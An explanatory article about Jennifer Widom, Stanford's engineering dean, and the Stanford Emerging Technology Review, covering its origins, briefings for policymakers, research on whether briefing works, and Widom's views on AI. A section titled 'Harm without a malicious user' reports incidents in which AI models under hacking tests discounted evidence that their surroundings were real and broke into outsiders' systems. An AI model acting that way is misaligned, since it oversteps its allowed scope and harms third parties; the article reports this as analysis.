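# Jennifer Widom on AI, technology policy and informing policymakers

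## Who Jennifer Widom is and what the Stanford Emerging Technology Review does

Jennifer Widom is a computer scientist and the dean of Stanford University's School of Engineering. She also co-chairs the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR, or "the Review"), a yearly report and briefing programme that explains ten technologies, including artificial intelligence, to American policymakers. The School of Engineering runs it with the Hoover Institution, Stanford's public policy research centre. Most of Widom's public remarks on AI and government come from the Review's launch events.

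Widom's own field is databases, not AI. She took a bachelor's degree in music at Indiana University in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science at Cornell in 1987, then worked at an IBM research centre in San Jose before joining the Stanford faculty in 1993. Her research group built systems for data that does not fit neatly into conventional tables: continuous streams, uncertain values, and records whose origins someone may need to trace. In autumn 2011 she taught one of Stanford's first three massive open online courses, an introduction to databases. She chaired the computer science department from 2009 to 2014. She became dean of the School of Engineering on 13 March 2017, cutting short a sabbatical in which she was teaching short courses on big data in 15 countries, according to Stanford News' *Computer scientist Jennifer Widom named dean of Stanford School of Engineering*. She still held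 the post in late November 2026, according to the school's *Dean* page.

Widom's aim as dean of building ties between engineering and the rest of Stanford helps to explain why she took on the Review. When she was appointed, she told Stanford News that she wanted every Stanford professor, in any field, to feel fortunate to have a top engineering school on campus. The engineers already worked closely with the medical school and the sciences. Myers recounts in *Defining the next era*, part of the school's centennial history, that Widom wanted similar ties with the humanities, law and business.

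### How the Review began

Accounts of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's origin usually start with a visit from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia and former telecoms entrepreneur, who asked what Stanford was thinking and doing about emerging technology. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Hoover, told the story at the launch of the first report, in a conversation transcribed in the Hoover Institution's *The Stanford Emerging Tech Review* (2023). She said she and her colleagues put together a day of material for Warner, which was "nowhere near enough". At the Washington launch in January 2024, whose transcript Hoover also published, Zegart said the visit had taken place "two years ago", which puts it around the start of 2022.

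Zegart then asked Widom whether engineering faculty were interested in policy or in how their work affected society. Widom said they were. She recalled inviting professors to two lunches, with about a dozen at each. She said people who were "usually very heads down" in their laboratories opened up and felt it was important that policymakers understood their work.

Widom chose her guests because she knew they cared about the policy side of their work, so the lunches show that Stanford had perhaps two dozen willing engineers but little about engineers in general. Her remarks in Washington are somewhat better evidence of enthusiasm. She told the audience that she had expected it to be hard to find a lead professor for each of the ten technologies, but had found one for each without difficulty.

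Other accounts give different origins for the project. According to Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* (2023), it began when Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state who directs Hoover, gathered professors from across campus at a series of lunches and then at a dinner at her house. The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2022) traces the idea to earlier symposiums and to a Hoover working group on technology, economics and governance, which Zegart led with the economist John Taylor. The three versions are compatible, since a working group could well have had the interest and a senator's question could have given it a reason to hurry. None of them dates the lunches, and it is unclear whether Rice's and Widom's were the same.

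Rice announced the Review on 30 November 2022, a year before its first report. She was speaking at a reception at Tech Track II, a Hoover symposium meant to bring the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley closer together, and described the need for "some translation" between the speed of change in the Valley and the way Washington acts. In the remarks quoted by the student newspaper, Widom talked about the campus, saying she had wanted the School of Engineering to be more collaborative and could not think of a better opportunity. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same day, so the founders had committed to the project before the surge of public interest in AI that followed.

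The first report came out at Stanford on 14 November 2023. It was 157 pages long, according to The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review* (2023), and drew on five of the university's seven schools and 11 of its 15 independent institutes.

### How the Review works

Rice said at that launch that "here at Hoover, we actually don't do the technology." Scientists and engineers explain what a technology is, how far it has come and where it may go next. Hoover contributes knowledge of how government works, experience in presenting ideas to officials, and contacts. Widom puts herself "on the technology side of this project", and when Zegart asked her in 2023 how the Review would reach Washington beyond the printed report, she referred much of the question back to Zegart.

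Each technology has a lead professor, who works with colleagues, postdoctoral researchers and students. Allison Okamura, a mechanical engineer, said the robotics section grew out of many conversations across several departments. Herbert Lin, a physicist by training and a cyber policy specialist at Hoover, is the Review's director and editor in chief. He also wrote the section on themes that cut across the ten fields, as Zegart told the audience at the 2025 launch.

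The 2026 edition is written for non-experts and covers ten fields: AI, semiconductors, robotics, quantum technologies, space, energy, neuroscience, materials science, cryptography (with computer security) and biotechnology (with synthetic biology). According to the Hoover Institution's release, every chapter covers the basic concepts, important recent advances, developments to watch over the next few years, and the technical, legal, regulatory and policy issues.

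The founders did not expect a yearly book to be enough, so they also planned podcasts, shorter reports and events in Washington. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who advises the project, warned them that a yearly book would not let policymakers keep up, Axios reported. In the year to January 2026, the Review's experts briefed senior officials in the White House, Congress, federal agencies and the intelligence services, and ran bootcamps for congressional staff. There is much less evidence that anyone in government uses the report, though Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, told the 2025 launch audience that he had read it consistently since the first edition.

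The report makes no policy recommendations. Rice said so at the Capitol launch in January 2026, according to the Hoover Institution's write-up: "This is about understanding the technologies themselves." She said better policy should follow from that understanding. Leaving out recommendations is useful in Washington, where a primer that made demands would soon look like lobbying. It also suits the partnership, since a hundred or so academics would struggle to agree on a legislative programme.

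The Review as a whole is not neutral. Hoover's 2026 release lists three observations that guide it, all of which express a point of view: American leadership in innovation matters, universities are essential to it and face growing risks, and Stanford is unusually well placed to see what is coming. Some speakers at the launch events have gone further. In January 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, urged Congress to pass the Create AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared computing power and data. At the same event the bioengineer Drew Endy asked for a federal laboratory to set measurement standards for biotechnology, and Lin criticised immigration rules that send foreign PhD graduates away. They were free to do this because the rule against recommendations applies to the report, not to its contributors. Widom campaigned less than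 her colleagues did, and she endorsed no bill and proposed no regulation in her conversation at the Stanford launch or her talk in Washington.

The review started with four co-chairs: Rice, Taylor, Widom and Zegart. By February 2025 Zegart was naming only Rice, Widom and herself, and the same three appear in the front matter of Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). Li's institute has also joined Hoover and the School of Engineering as a named partner.

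The number of contributors is harder to pin down because the counts include different groups. In November 2023 Zegart gave the figures as 75 faculty, 20 postdoctoral researchers and more than a dozen undergraduates. Two months later Widom roughly matched that total, putting faculty, postdocs and students together at "about 100". At the 2025 launch, Zegart spoke of 100 faculty across 40 departments and institutes, according to the Hoover Institution's (2025) transcript. For 2026 Hoover gave a figure of more than 100 scientists, engineers and policy experts across the same number of departments and institutes. The Review may have grown by a third in just over a year, from 75 to 100, but the figures aren't enough to tell because the later totals also include policy experts.

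### The record of Widom's remarks

Widom has not written a book or a long essay on technology policy. Her views have to come from a handful of occasions, some much better documented than others:

- **30 November 2022:** speech at the reception where Rice announced the Review. A few quoted sentences survive in The Stanford Daily.
- **Around 2023:** introductory video with Rice. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review website has a summary, which mostly treats the two speakers as one voice.
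- **14 November 2023:** conversation with Zegart at the Stanford launch, with a transcript.
- **25 January 2024:** talk at the Washington launch, built on five questions about the problem the Review is meant to solve, with a transcript.
- **28 January 2026:** panel at the Capitol launch. Hoover published a write-up with short quotations, and the Hoover Institution's event page has a list of speakers but no transcript.
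- **March 2026:** a Hoover video.

The list omits the launch of 25 February 2025, held in a Senate office building, because Widom did not speak in the panel discussion or the questions that followed. Zegart did name her there as a co-chair. Widom's next appearance at one of the Review's launches came two years after her talk in Washington. AI changed a great deal in that time, so her remarks from 2023 and early 2024 are evidence only of what she thought then.

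The sources also differ in how closely they follow her words. The transcripts contain errors (SETR appears as "CDER", and Widom's surname once as "Whittem"), but they preserve whole answers, including hesitations. Write-ups are more selective. The Hoover Institution published both a transcript and a write-up of the Stanford launch, so the two can be compared. In the transcript, Widom called Stanford's faculty "generally impartial". The write-up omits "generally" and refers to their "impartial explanation of the technology". When Zegart asked what she found most exhilarating, Widom talked about the breadth of engineering, beginning with materials science, but the write-up emphasizes human health. Both changes are minor, but they make her sound smoother than she was. Only a similar write-up is available for the Capitol launch in 2026, so her quoted words from that day deserve more trust than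 the paraphrase around them.

Widom signed some texts jointly, so their wording cannot be attributed to her alone. *Tech New World* (Rice, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) presented the project in the magazine *Hoover Digest* under the names of all four original co-chairs. The forewords to the Review are also joint statements. In *SETR 2026* (Rice, 2026), the co-chairs warn that the universities' role as engines of innovation is at growing risk. Widom put her name to that warning, but it is not fair to quote the sentence as hers, since nobody outside the group knows who drafted it or who would have put it differently. The co-chairs do have different concerns. When asked on the same stage what worried them most about technology, Widom named misuse and Zegart named the divisions in American society.

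The Review's chapters are even weaker evidence of Widom's own views, because specialists in each field supply the content and Lin edits the whole. The AI chapter shows what Stanford is telling policymakers about AI under an initiative that Widom helps to lead, but only her own remarks can show whether she shares a particular judgement in it.

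## Why technologists should explain their work to Washington

Widom made her fullest case for the Review in a January 2024 talk in Washington, which she built around five questions. According to the Hoover Institution's transcript, she has used and taught these questions throughout her career as a way to explain a project: what problem are we trying to solve, why is it important, why is it hard, why has nobody solved it before, and what is our contribution?

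### Widom's five answers

Widom said policymakers need an accessible way to learn about technologies that are complex and change quickly. Explanations have to be ones they can follow in the time they have. Government was the primary audience, but she named two others. People in industry who develop and market a technology would benefit from better understanding its foundations and where it may be going. The general public also needs some understanding, since she felt that "a veil of mystery and even fear" surrounds some of these technologies.

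Widom said the problem matters because officials make critical decisions both about these technologies and based on them. A senator might vote on an AI bill, for example, while an agency might use an AI system to screen benefit claims. The agency's managers need to know where the system fails, even if they never regulate anything.

Widom then discussed the knowledge gap between what is happening in a technology and what government understands of it. She said the gap could affect American leadership and national security, but gave no case in which it had. Senator Mark Warner, who spoke before her and chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, came closer to giving one. He said the government's China analysts knew less about the American technology market than a first-year associate at Goldman Sachs, because restrictions kept them looking abroad. That gap obviously harms security,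 but a primer would not have closed it because the restrictions caused it.

Widom did not say how large the gap is. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) gives a rough idea for local government. In its 2022 and 2023 surveys, 54% of local policymakers did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, but 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. Feeling uninformed is also an imperfect measure of being uninformed. Members of Congress have more staff and more at stake, so the figure may not apply to them.

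The Stanford School of Engineering's announcement of the 2023 edition listed the knowledge gap first among four observations and said policymakers needed better resources for understanding technology. The Hoover Institution's 2026 release left the gap out of its three observations, but it quoted Widom making the point herself, saying that staying informed was "critical for policymakers and private sector leaders."

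Her third answer explained why the problem is hard. She asked the Washington audience how many of them fully understood what a large language model is based on. She said nobody did, then made an exception for the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who was in the room, and added that she herself "kind of" understood it. She faulted both experts and officials. Some experts aren't interested in explaining their work, some lack the patience, and some lack the skill. Officials don't always have the patience to learn something so complex and fast-moving, and the experts may not have pitched it at the right level.

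Widom mentioned interest, patience and skill, which are qualities of individuals, but not incentives. Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, put more of the blame on universities. Researchers who want to work with government run short of time, get little credit for it toward tenure and promotion, and have few chances to learn how policy works. If that is right, deans can address part of the problem that professors' patience cannot.

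Her fourth answer is the weakest. She argued that nobody had solved the problem before because doing so takes an unusual ecosystem. Stanford has one, she said, with an engineering school inside a strong liberal arts university, on the same campus as all the professional schools. "Really, nowhere else is comparable," she said. This may explain why Stanford could do the job, but not why it still needed doing. Congress once had its own staff for it, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote reports on technical subjects for committees from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Part of the obstacle was therefore political.

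Others were also working on the problem when Widom spoke. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* describes three educational briefings on AI for senators in the summer of 2023. That August, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI ran a boot camp on AI for congressional staff. The Review is novel mainly for its breadth, covering ten fields in one volume, with a new edition every year.

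The contribution, Widom's last answer, was the partnership with Hoover itself. She had learned only recently how much Hoover's half of it mattered.

### How Washington reads

At the Stanford launch in November 2023, Widom admitted that she didn't "really know that well how Washington works." A video call with the Review's advisory committee had been an eye-opener, according to the Hoover Institution's (2023) transcript. She had learned that you can't write what you think is an amazing paper, hand it to your congressman and expect him to sit down at night, read it all and come back with questions. (Two months later she told the Washington audience that she expected them to go home and read their copies that night, presumably as a joke.)

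Widom concluded that the Review needed "a multifaceted approach". Zegart said they would work as engineers do, building a prototype quickly, learning from its failures and trying again. They would take briefings to Washington instead of waiting for policymakers to come to Stanford. Besides the podcasts, she mentioned a seminar series and "Ask the Professor".

Much of this happened. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, contributors took the report to the National Security Council, the State Department and the Defense Department, among others, around the launch of the 2025 edition. They also made a podcast series, *The Interconnect*, with the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank.

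The Review also brings congressional staff to California. The Hoover Institution's *About the Program* describes a one-day seminar on the Stanford campus with lectures, laboratory visits and a keynote address from Widom and Rice. Hoover pays for flights, ground transport and meals. The seminar is open to mid-level and senior staff in permanent jobs, and applicants must explain in up to 500 words why they want to attend. Aiming at staff makes sense if members won't read the report, because staff advise them.

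In August 2017, Stanford held its third annual cyber bootcamp, a three-day event with role-playing exercises for nearly three dozen House and Senate staffers. Zegart said in Campus Technology's *Stanford Hosts Cyber Bootcamp for Congressional Staffers* (2017) that many staffers had said this was the kind of help they needed.

Some people at the 2024 launch wanted a more lasting solution than a day of lectures, which can't turn a staffer into a technologist. Tim Persons, a former chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, said that travelling between Washington and the Bay Area was like switching from Martian to Venusian. Li replied that less than 1% of Americans with advanced computer science degrees go into government. Her institute was paying for technical students to work in federal agencies and congressional offices. This makes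 technical knowledge available inside government when a decision comes up, but it reaches far fewer offices than a report does.

Widom also argued that experts benefit from explaining their work. She said in Washington that faculty don't often make the effort to address a lay audience, and that they welcomed the chance to learn how. Faculty and students increasingly want to understand how their work affects society, an interest she called fairly recent but clear. At the Stanford launch, she said professors had learned new ways to talk to colleagues elsewhere on campus. She based these claims on her own observation of people who had agreed to take part.

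### From understanding to better policy

Widom ended her Washington talk with the hope that dialogue and understanding would help to secure the country's leadership in innovation. Her argument depends on the unstated assumption that officials who understand a technology better will make better policy about it. Rice stated this at the Capitol launch in 2026, according to the Hoover Institution. She had sounded less sure when she closed the 2024 event, where she said that human beings tend to be good at knowledge and "not always so great at the wisdom side."

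Warner had already given the 2024 audience two reasons for doubt. One was that he could not think of a subject "less linear" for him than AI, because spending more time on it didn't mean he was getting any smarter. Warner had a telecoms background, expert staff and classified briefings, so if study did little for him, a yearly primer may do little for a member with none of those advantages. But someone who finds AI more confusing after long study may have lost some false confidence, which is also a form of understanding.

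Warner's other doubt weakens the premise more. He estimated that 80% of members of Congress agreed they should act on child safety online at least, yet as of January 2024 they still hadn't. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, he had thought it obvious that political advertisements on Facebook should carry the same disclosures as those on television, but Congress had done nothing about that either. He took little comfort when technology executives all raised their hands to tell senators that AI needed regulation. Warner attributed the failure to politics, which a clearer explanation of how social media works would not have changed. He said Republicans disliked regulation, Democrats were infatuated with technology, and Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, had left the companies with no responsibility at all.

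Warner wasn't sure about the Review's format either. Years earlier he had asked the CIA, the Commerce Department and other agencies for their lists of critical technologies, and every list was different. He still wondered whether such a list focuses attention or limits it, since a breakthrough could make the list outdated while the government was slowly acting on it. The Review's yearly revisions partly address this worry. The 2026 edition, for example, added a chapter on quantum technologies.

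The best reply to Warner is that understanding may be necessary for good policy without being sufficient. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2023) introduced its boot camp by saying that Congress must understand AI before it can regulate it effectively. On this view, Congress knew enough to act on child safety but lacked the votes, and it may still lack the knowledge to act on AI. Warner's own behaviour supports this reply. At the end of his remarks, he asked Stanford to teach him more about biotechnology, and he wanted universities to give policymakers continuous help with these questions.

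The reply succeeds, but it supports a weaker claim than Rice's. If a good law needs understanding along with votes, time and political courage, then the Review is valuable only when understanding is the only thing missing, and nobody at the launches tried to say how often that happens. Not every legislator needs to understand a bill, either, as long as enough of them trust a colleague who does.

Another argument for the Review, which Widom didn't make, is that lobbyists may otherwise do the explaining. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* reports interviews with people involved in the state's health policy. One interviewee recalled that budget cuts had abolished the state assembly's research office, and that afterwards the people with subject expertise "were the lobbyists now." When the alternative is a company's lobbyist, a university briefing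 can be worth having even if it changes few votes. But the interviews also support Warner's point, since political calculation often outweighed research, especially on controversial issues.

### Evidence on whether briefing works

Researchers have tested parts of the premise in experiments, mostly on subjects other than technology. A trial in the US Congress comes closest to the Review's setting. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. Trained staff asked each office in one group what it needed to know about child and family policy, then set up meetings with researchers who had the right expertise. The other group received publicly available research materials. The trial therefore compared conversation with reading, which is close to the choice Widom faced after her call with the advisory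 committee.

Conversation did better, but the results were modest. Offices that met researchers placed 7% more value on research as a way of understanding issues, and about 23% more of them introduced child and family bills that mentioned research evidence. They did not introduce more child and family bills overall or place more value on using research directly to develop policy. A bill that cites research can still be a bad one. Crowley and Scott also helped to develop the programme they were testing.

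That programme began with what each office wanted to know, which is a lesson for the Review. In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Crowley and Scott warn of the limits of simply pushing science at policymakers and recommend building trust between the two groups. A printed report on ten technologies chosen at Stanford mostly pushes science at policymakers. Briefings and laboratory visits leave more room for officials' own questions.

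The trial also offers some support for Widom's claim about what experts gain. Crowley and colleagues randomised 226 researchers as well. Those who received training and help in meeting congressional offices came to see policy work as more useful to their research, while those who received only standard training materials came to see it as less useful.

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, studied legislators' decisions more directly. Working as an intern for the veterans caucus in an unnamed state legislature, he briefed 76 legislators one to one on randomly selected bills. The briefings raised the rate at which they cosponsored those bills by 60%. When he pointed out a drafting error in one bill, the legislators he told became less likely to support it. This is encouraging for Widom because it suggests that they were responding to what he told them and not just to the attention.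 Among legislators who only shared an office with someone he had briefed, the effect was nearly 80% as large, so a bootcamp for a few dozen staffers might also influence colleagues who don't attend.

But the briefings worked mainly on legislators who were already inclined to agree. The others stayed unconvinced, so better information pushed the two groups further apart. If AI policy works the same way, explaining the technology well could help each side argue more fluently for what it already wanted. Zelizer found a different pattern when a bipartisan caucus discussed bills: support rose most among members of the party opposite the bill's sponsor. A summary of his later paper on such discussions is titled *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*. His experiments also covered only bipartisan, broadly supported issues such as veterans' benefits, and AI regulation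 is more contentious.

One experiment did deal with AI. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI policy, some gave expert information and some just described the organisation. Stories were as effective as technical information, according to *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on how AI policy gets onto the American agenda. An article about the experiment, LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), advises campaigners that facts and arguments are only part of the case. The result suggests that a careful account of how a language model works may win no more attention than a good anecdote. It doesn't show that explanation is useless, because an office can answer an email without understanding the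 technology.

The Review's public announcements contain no comparable evidence about its own work. They list events and the departments its experts have visited, but not what any official learned or did differently afterwards. The staff programme would be the easiest part to test. If Hoover had more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and check months later whether those admitted and those turned away differed in what they knew or in the bills their offices wrote. Comparing attendees with the rest of Congress would prove little, because applicants have to explain their interest and those who attend are probably keen already.

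## What Widom says AI promises and threatens

Widom's impression is that officials who talk to her about the Review now ask mostly about AI. At the Capitol launch in January 2026, she said that about a third of their questions were about AI when she began discussing the project in Washington two years earlier. "Now it seems to be 95% AI," she said, according to the Hoover Institution's write-up. This is awkward for the co-chair of a report on ten technologies, who has tried at each launch where she spoke to interest people in the other nine.

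### Promise beyond AI

At the Stanford launch in November 2023, Zegart asked Widom what she found most exhilarating about emerging technology. "You'll all think I'm gonna say AI," Widom replied, according to the Hoover Institution's transcript. She said she was very excited about AI and the rest of computer science, but perhaps most excited about the breadth of engineering. Her examples came from fields she had known little about before she became dean, including materials science and synthetic biology. She said new nanomaterials are key to energy and therefore to the future of the planet. She valued synthetic biology, which uses engineering methods to modify living things, for what it could do for human health.

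Widom declined to single out AI, but that did not mean she thought it minor. At the same event, the chemical engineer Zhenan Bao hoped that AI would one day help predict the best material for a given job, so progress in materials may partly be progress in AI. Widom has long seen computer science in a similar way. The summary of an undated podcast interview, the Stanford School of Engineering's *Jennifer Widom*, describes how she has watched the field grow from a niche subject into one that promises help with health care and sustainability.

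In 2026 she urged her Capitol audience to take a copy of the report and read about biotechnology because, in Hoover's paraphrase, the field now raises important questions about which research people should and should not do. This is the closest Widom comes at any of the launches to suggesting that some research should be off limits, and she was talking about biology. The write-up gives no example of such research. Lin had offered one reason for concern in 2023, when he said that some work in synthetic biology that used to take a PhD was now possible in a high school laboratory.

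The report Widom recommends has a different emphasis on biotechnology. In the executive summary of Stanford University's 2026 edition, the main points on the subject are that the United States is executing its strategy badly, that it relies too heavily on private investment, and that China is using two decades of spending to take the lead. All three are reasons to do more biotechnology, and faster, and none concerns research that scientists should leave alone.

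### AI in education

"AI is absolutely going to change education, from K–12 through higher education," Widom said at the Capitol. She said teachers would have to fundamentally rethink their courses, which she called "super exciting", though she acknowledged that this would mean a lot of work for them and for the people who run schools and universities.

Her own university is already doing some of this. In Stanford Report's *Jonathan Levin on AI's impact at Stanford* (2025), the university's president said some professors now required students to use AI for research, coding or presentations. Others wanted students to think and write without it, and had gone back to oral exams and handwritten exams in blue books. In November 2026 Stanford announced $10 million to help departments redesign whole majors. According to Stanford Report's *Stanford invests $10 million to rethink majors for the AI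 age* (2026), departments can apply for up to $750,000 each from winter quarter 2027, enough for about 13 redesigns at the full amount. They will have to decide where to use AI and where to exclude it.

Jay Hamilton, the vice provost who leads the effort, wants students to learn to work both with and without AI. In *$10 million grant set to aid curriculum changes amid AI rise* (Weiner, 2026), he compares doing a task without AI to "building a muscle". He argues that someone who has learned to write will be better at editing what an AI produces.

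Stanford's introductory programming course, taught in Widom's own school, already combines the two. Kubota (2026) describes an assignment called "Infinite Story", in which students code an adventure game from scratch and then use ChatGPT to continue the story indefinitely. Mehran Sahami, who teaches the course, says he includes the tools because they make programmers more productive, employers expect graduates to know them, and students will use them even if the university bans them. The part students code from scratch is also worth keeping, because a student who has never written a program unaided is badly placed to notice flaws in AI-assisted code. The Review's 2026 AI chapter cites a study in which developers with AI coding assistants wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure.

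Widom is probably right that AI will change coursework, but it is too early to tell whether what students learn from the new courses will justify her excitement. Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, told Stanford Report in 2025 that the university was still in the early stages of adapting to AI tools.

### Misuse and other worries

In 2023, Zegart asked Widom about fears as well as hopes. Widom said her biggest concern was people using technology for purposes that "everyone in this room would agree are not productive for society". She was talking about emerging technology in general and gave no example.

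Earlier in the same conversation, she had said that engineers' work can be confusing and "almost scary sometimes", and that some of the technologies in the Review were "really scary at this moment in time", though she did not say which ones. In Washington two months later, she suggested that better understanding might relieve the public's fear. An explanation may calm someone who fears a chatbot for the wrong reasons, but it may also alarm someone who had never thought about engineered viruses, so reading the Review won't necessarily reassure people.

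Senator Warner gave the examples that Widom had left out. At the Washington launch, according to the Hoover Institution's transcript, he named elections and financial markets as two areas where existing AI tools could already do great harm. In elections, deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people) could spread disinformation faster and on a larger scale than before. In financial markets, he suggested, a criminal with AI tools would target smaller companies rather than the 50 largest, for instance with false product reviews. He and Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, were considering triple damages for anyone who used AI to do something already illegal. This remedy makes sense if the problem is misuse, because it punishes the user without restricting the technology.

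People agree less about what counts as misuse than Widom's answer implies. Most would condemn election fraud, but military uses are harder to judge. These came up later on the same stage, when Rice interviewed Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded Netscape. Rice said that every technology has become a weapon of war. Andreessen described a small drone, made by a company his firm had backed, that flies through a building ahead of soldiers, maps it and identifies who is armed. He thought such machines could greatly reduce deaths among both soldiers and civilians. Most of that audience would consider it misuse if a secret police force used the same drone, so calling something misuse is a judgement about who is using the tool as well as what it does.

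Andreessen's main worry was caution. He attacked the precautionary principle, which he defined as a rule that the builders of a new technology must prove it harmless before releasing it. He said this rule would have stopped fire, the wheel, the car and electricity. He accepted that technologies can do harm as well as good, and said the questions they raise are too important to leave to technologists. His argument works against a demand for complete proof of safety, which no one could meet, but less well against testing in proportion to the danger. He compared the principle to the approval of new drugs, which delays medicines but still lets many of them through.

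Widom took no side on precaution. Her worry about misuse is fairly compatible with Andreessen's position, since a builder can hardly prove in advance that nobody will misuse a product.

Zegart said she was most concerned about "us", meaning a divided society that doesn't believe in truth or listen. She called this a human worry and not a technological one. It underlies Widom's worry, because a deepfake does more damage among people who already distrust one another. It is also harder to act on, because Congress could pass Warner's triple damages but can't make Americans trust each other by passing a bill.

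Fei-Fei Li gave the broadest answer, at the Washington launch. She called existential risk, the risk that AI might destroy humanity or permanently wreck its future, a respectable topic for academic discussion, but she put more weight on "tangible, urgent social risks", listing disinformation, the effect on jobs, privacy, and fairness or bias. Several of these can arise without anyone misusing AI in any ordinary sense, as when a company replaces its call centre with a chatbot or a hospital harms patients with a biased model that it bought in good faith.

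Li also opposed "sweeping calls of stopping AI" and preferred to update the rules that agencies already apply to medicine, finance and the environment. She had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful systems, and she asked whether anyone who signed it had paused. That was a fair criticism of the letter's effectiveness, but a failed appeal for a voluntary pause is little evidence of whether a pause would have been wise. In 2026 she was still asking people not to take an overly negative view of AI.

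### Risk in the Review's AI chapter

The AI chapter of Stanford University's 2026 Review, written by specialists in September 2025, gives a fuller list of dangers than Widom did. It covers seven: systems that can't explain their conclusions, bias, vulnerability to attack, deepfakes, loss of privacy, overtrust, and hallucinations (plausible but false output).

In one of the chapter's examples, changing a few pixels in a way the eye can't see can make a system read a stop sign as a yield sign. In another, a Stanford professor asked an AI for ten of her publications and got five real ones and five invented ones. When she pointed out the errors, it made up two more. Deepfakes disrupted the 2024 US elections less than many people had feared, according to the chapter, and cruder fakes were more common. The chapter predicts that within five to ten years AI will be part of more people's work or replace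 them entirely, and it warns that retraining won't help if there are no new jobs to train for.

Only deepfakes and deliberate attacks clearly involve someone with bad intentions. Most of the other items are faults in the systems or mistakes by well-meaning users. The executive summary does mention the growing use of AI by "both good and bad actors", which is closer to Widom's concern.

Catastrophic risk has become less prominent. On the Stanford Emerging Technology Review website, one of three key takeaways from the 2025 edition was that researchers and companies would strongly oppose mandatory rules for AI, even rules meant to prevent catastrophes. In 2026, a takeaway about nations competing to shape global AI rules replaced it. The website's summary of the 2026 chapter also cuts the list of risks to four examples, leaving out overtrust, privacy and attacks. Busy officials are more likely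 to read the summary than the chapter, and overtrust is a risk they can act on immediately.

### Harm without a malicious user

Misuse does not include misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described four incidents that show the difference. During tests of their hacking ability, its models broke into outsiders' real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

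Nobody involved wanted to attack those outsiders. Human error made the incidents possible, so they were partly accidents. But Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Triple damages for criminals would not have helped, since no criminal was involved. The useful remedies are for the developer to isolate tests properly, monitor what models do, and train them to stop when the facts no longer match their instructions.

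The Review's AI chapter comes nearest to this in a passage on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It warns of "goal drift", when an agent loses track of its original objective and turns to less relevant ones. It groups this with other reliability problems, such as agents getting stuck in loops or using up their computing resources. Anthropic's models failed in almost the opposite way, by sticking to the task when they should have questioned it, so even an official who had read the chapter closely would have been poorly prepared for the incidents.

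It would be unfair to hold this against Widom's 2023 answer, because Zegart asked only for her greatest worry and the incidents came almost three years later. Misuse also remains a serious danger, and a model that can break into a company by mistake can also do it for a thief. The transcripts of Widom's remarks in 2023 and 2024 and Hoover's write-up of the 2026 panel contain no statement by her on misalignment, loss of human control, a pause in AI development or a specific AI law. Li, speaking on the same programme in Washington, addressed both existential risk and the pause, but the moderator had asked Li about AI directly, and nobody put those questions to Widom.

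## What universities contribute to AI research

At the Stanford launch in November 2023, Zegart asked Widom what universities add to innovation and what difficulties they face. Widom said the most important thing about academic work is that "it's not market driven, it's curiosity driven," according to the Hoover Institution's transcript. Professors choose problems they find interesting, challenging or important, and they don't need to make a profit. She said they are "generally impartial" when they explain a technology, and that they care about problems companies might not pursue in the same way, such as sustainability and curing disease. Universities are at a disadvantage in AI because they lack the massive amounts of compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, that companies have. She said Stanford might therefore have to innovate "maybe differently from where the companies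 are going."

This argument rests mainly on universities' freedom from the market, which explains why professors can follow their curiosity and why officials might trust them, but also why professors can't afford the computers.

### The neural network example

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells and joined by adjustable numbers called weights. It learns from examples by changing the weights to improve its answers. According to a machine-generated summary of a Hoover video from March 2026, Widom gives neural networks as an example of research that proved useful decades later, once enough data and compute were available. In the foreword to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's Review, Widom and her two co-chairs write that today's AI revolution began fifty years ago with university research into neural networks.

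In 1959 Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his student Ted Hoff devised a learning rule called least mean squares. A machine using the rule multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with the right answer. It then changes each weight by a small fraction of the error times that weight's input before moving to the next example. Within a year Widrow had used the rule to train ADALINE, a shoebox-sized device that worked as a single artificial neuron, according to Stanford Magazine's *Trailblazer of Computers That Learn*. In a 1963 film he used ADALINE and its successors to transcribe spoken words and forecast rain.

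A single layer of such neurons can learn only simple distinctions, and can't learn "one or the other, but not both", for example. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT set out limits of this kind in 1969, and interest in the field fell. Extra layers solve this problem, but training them requires working out how much each hidden weight contributed to the error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, from the University of California, San Diego and Carnegie Mellon, popularised backpropagation, which does this by passing the error backwards through the layers.

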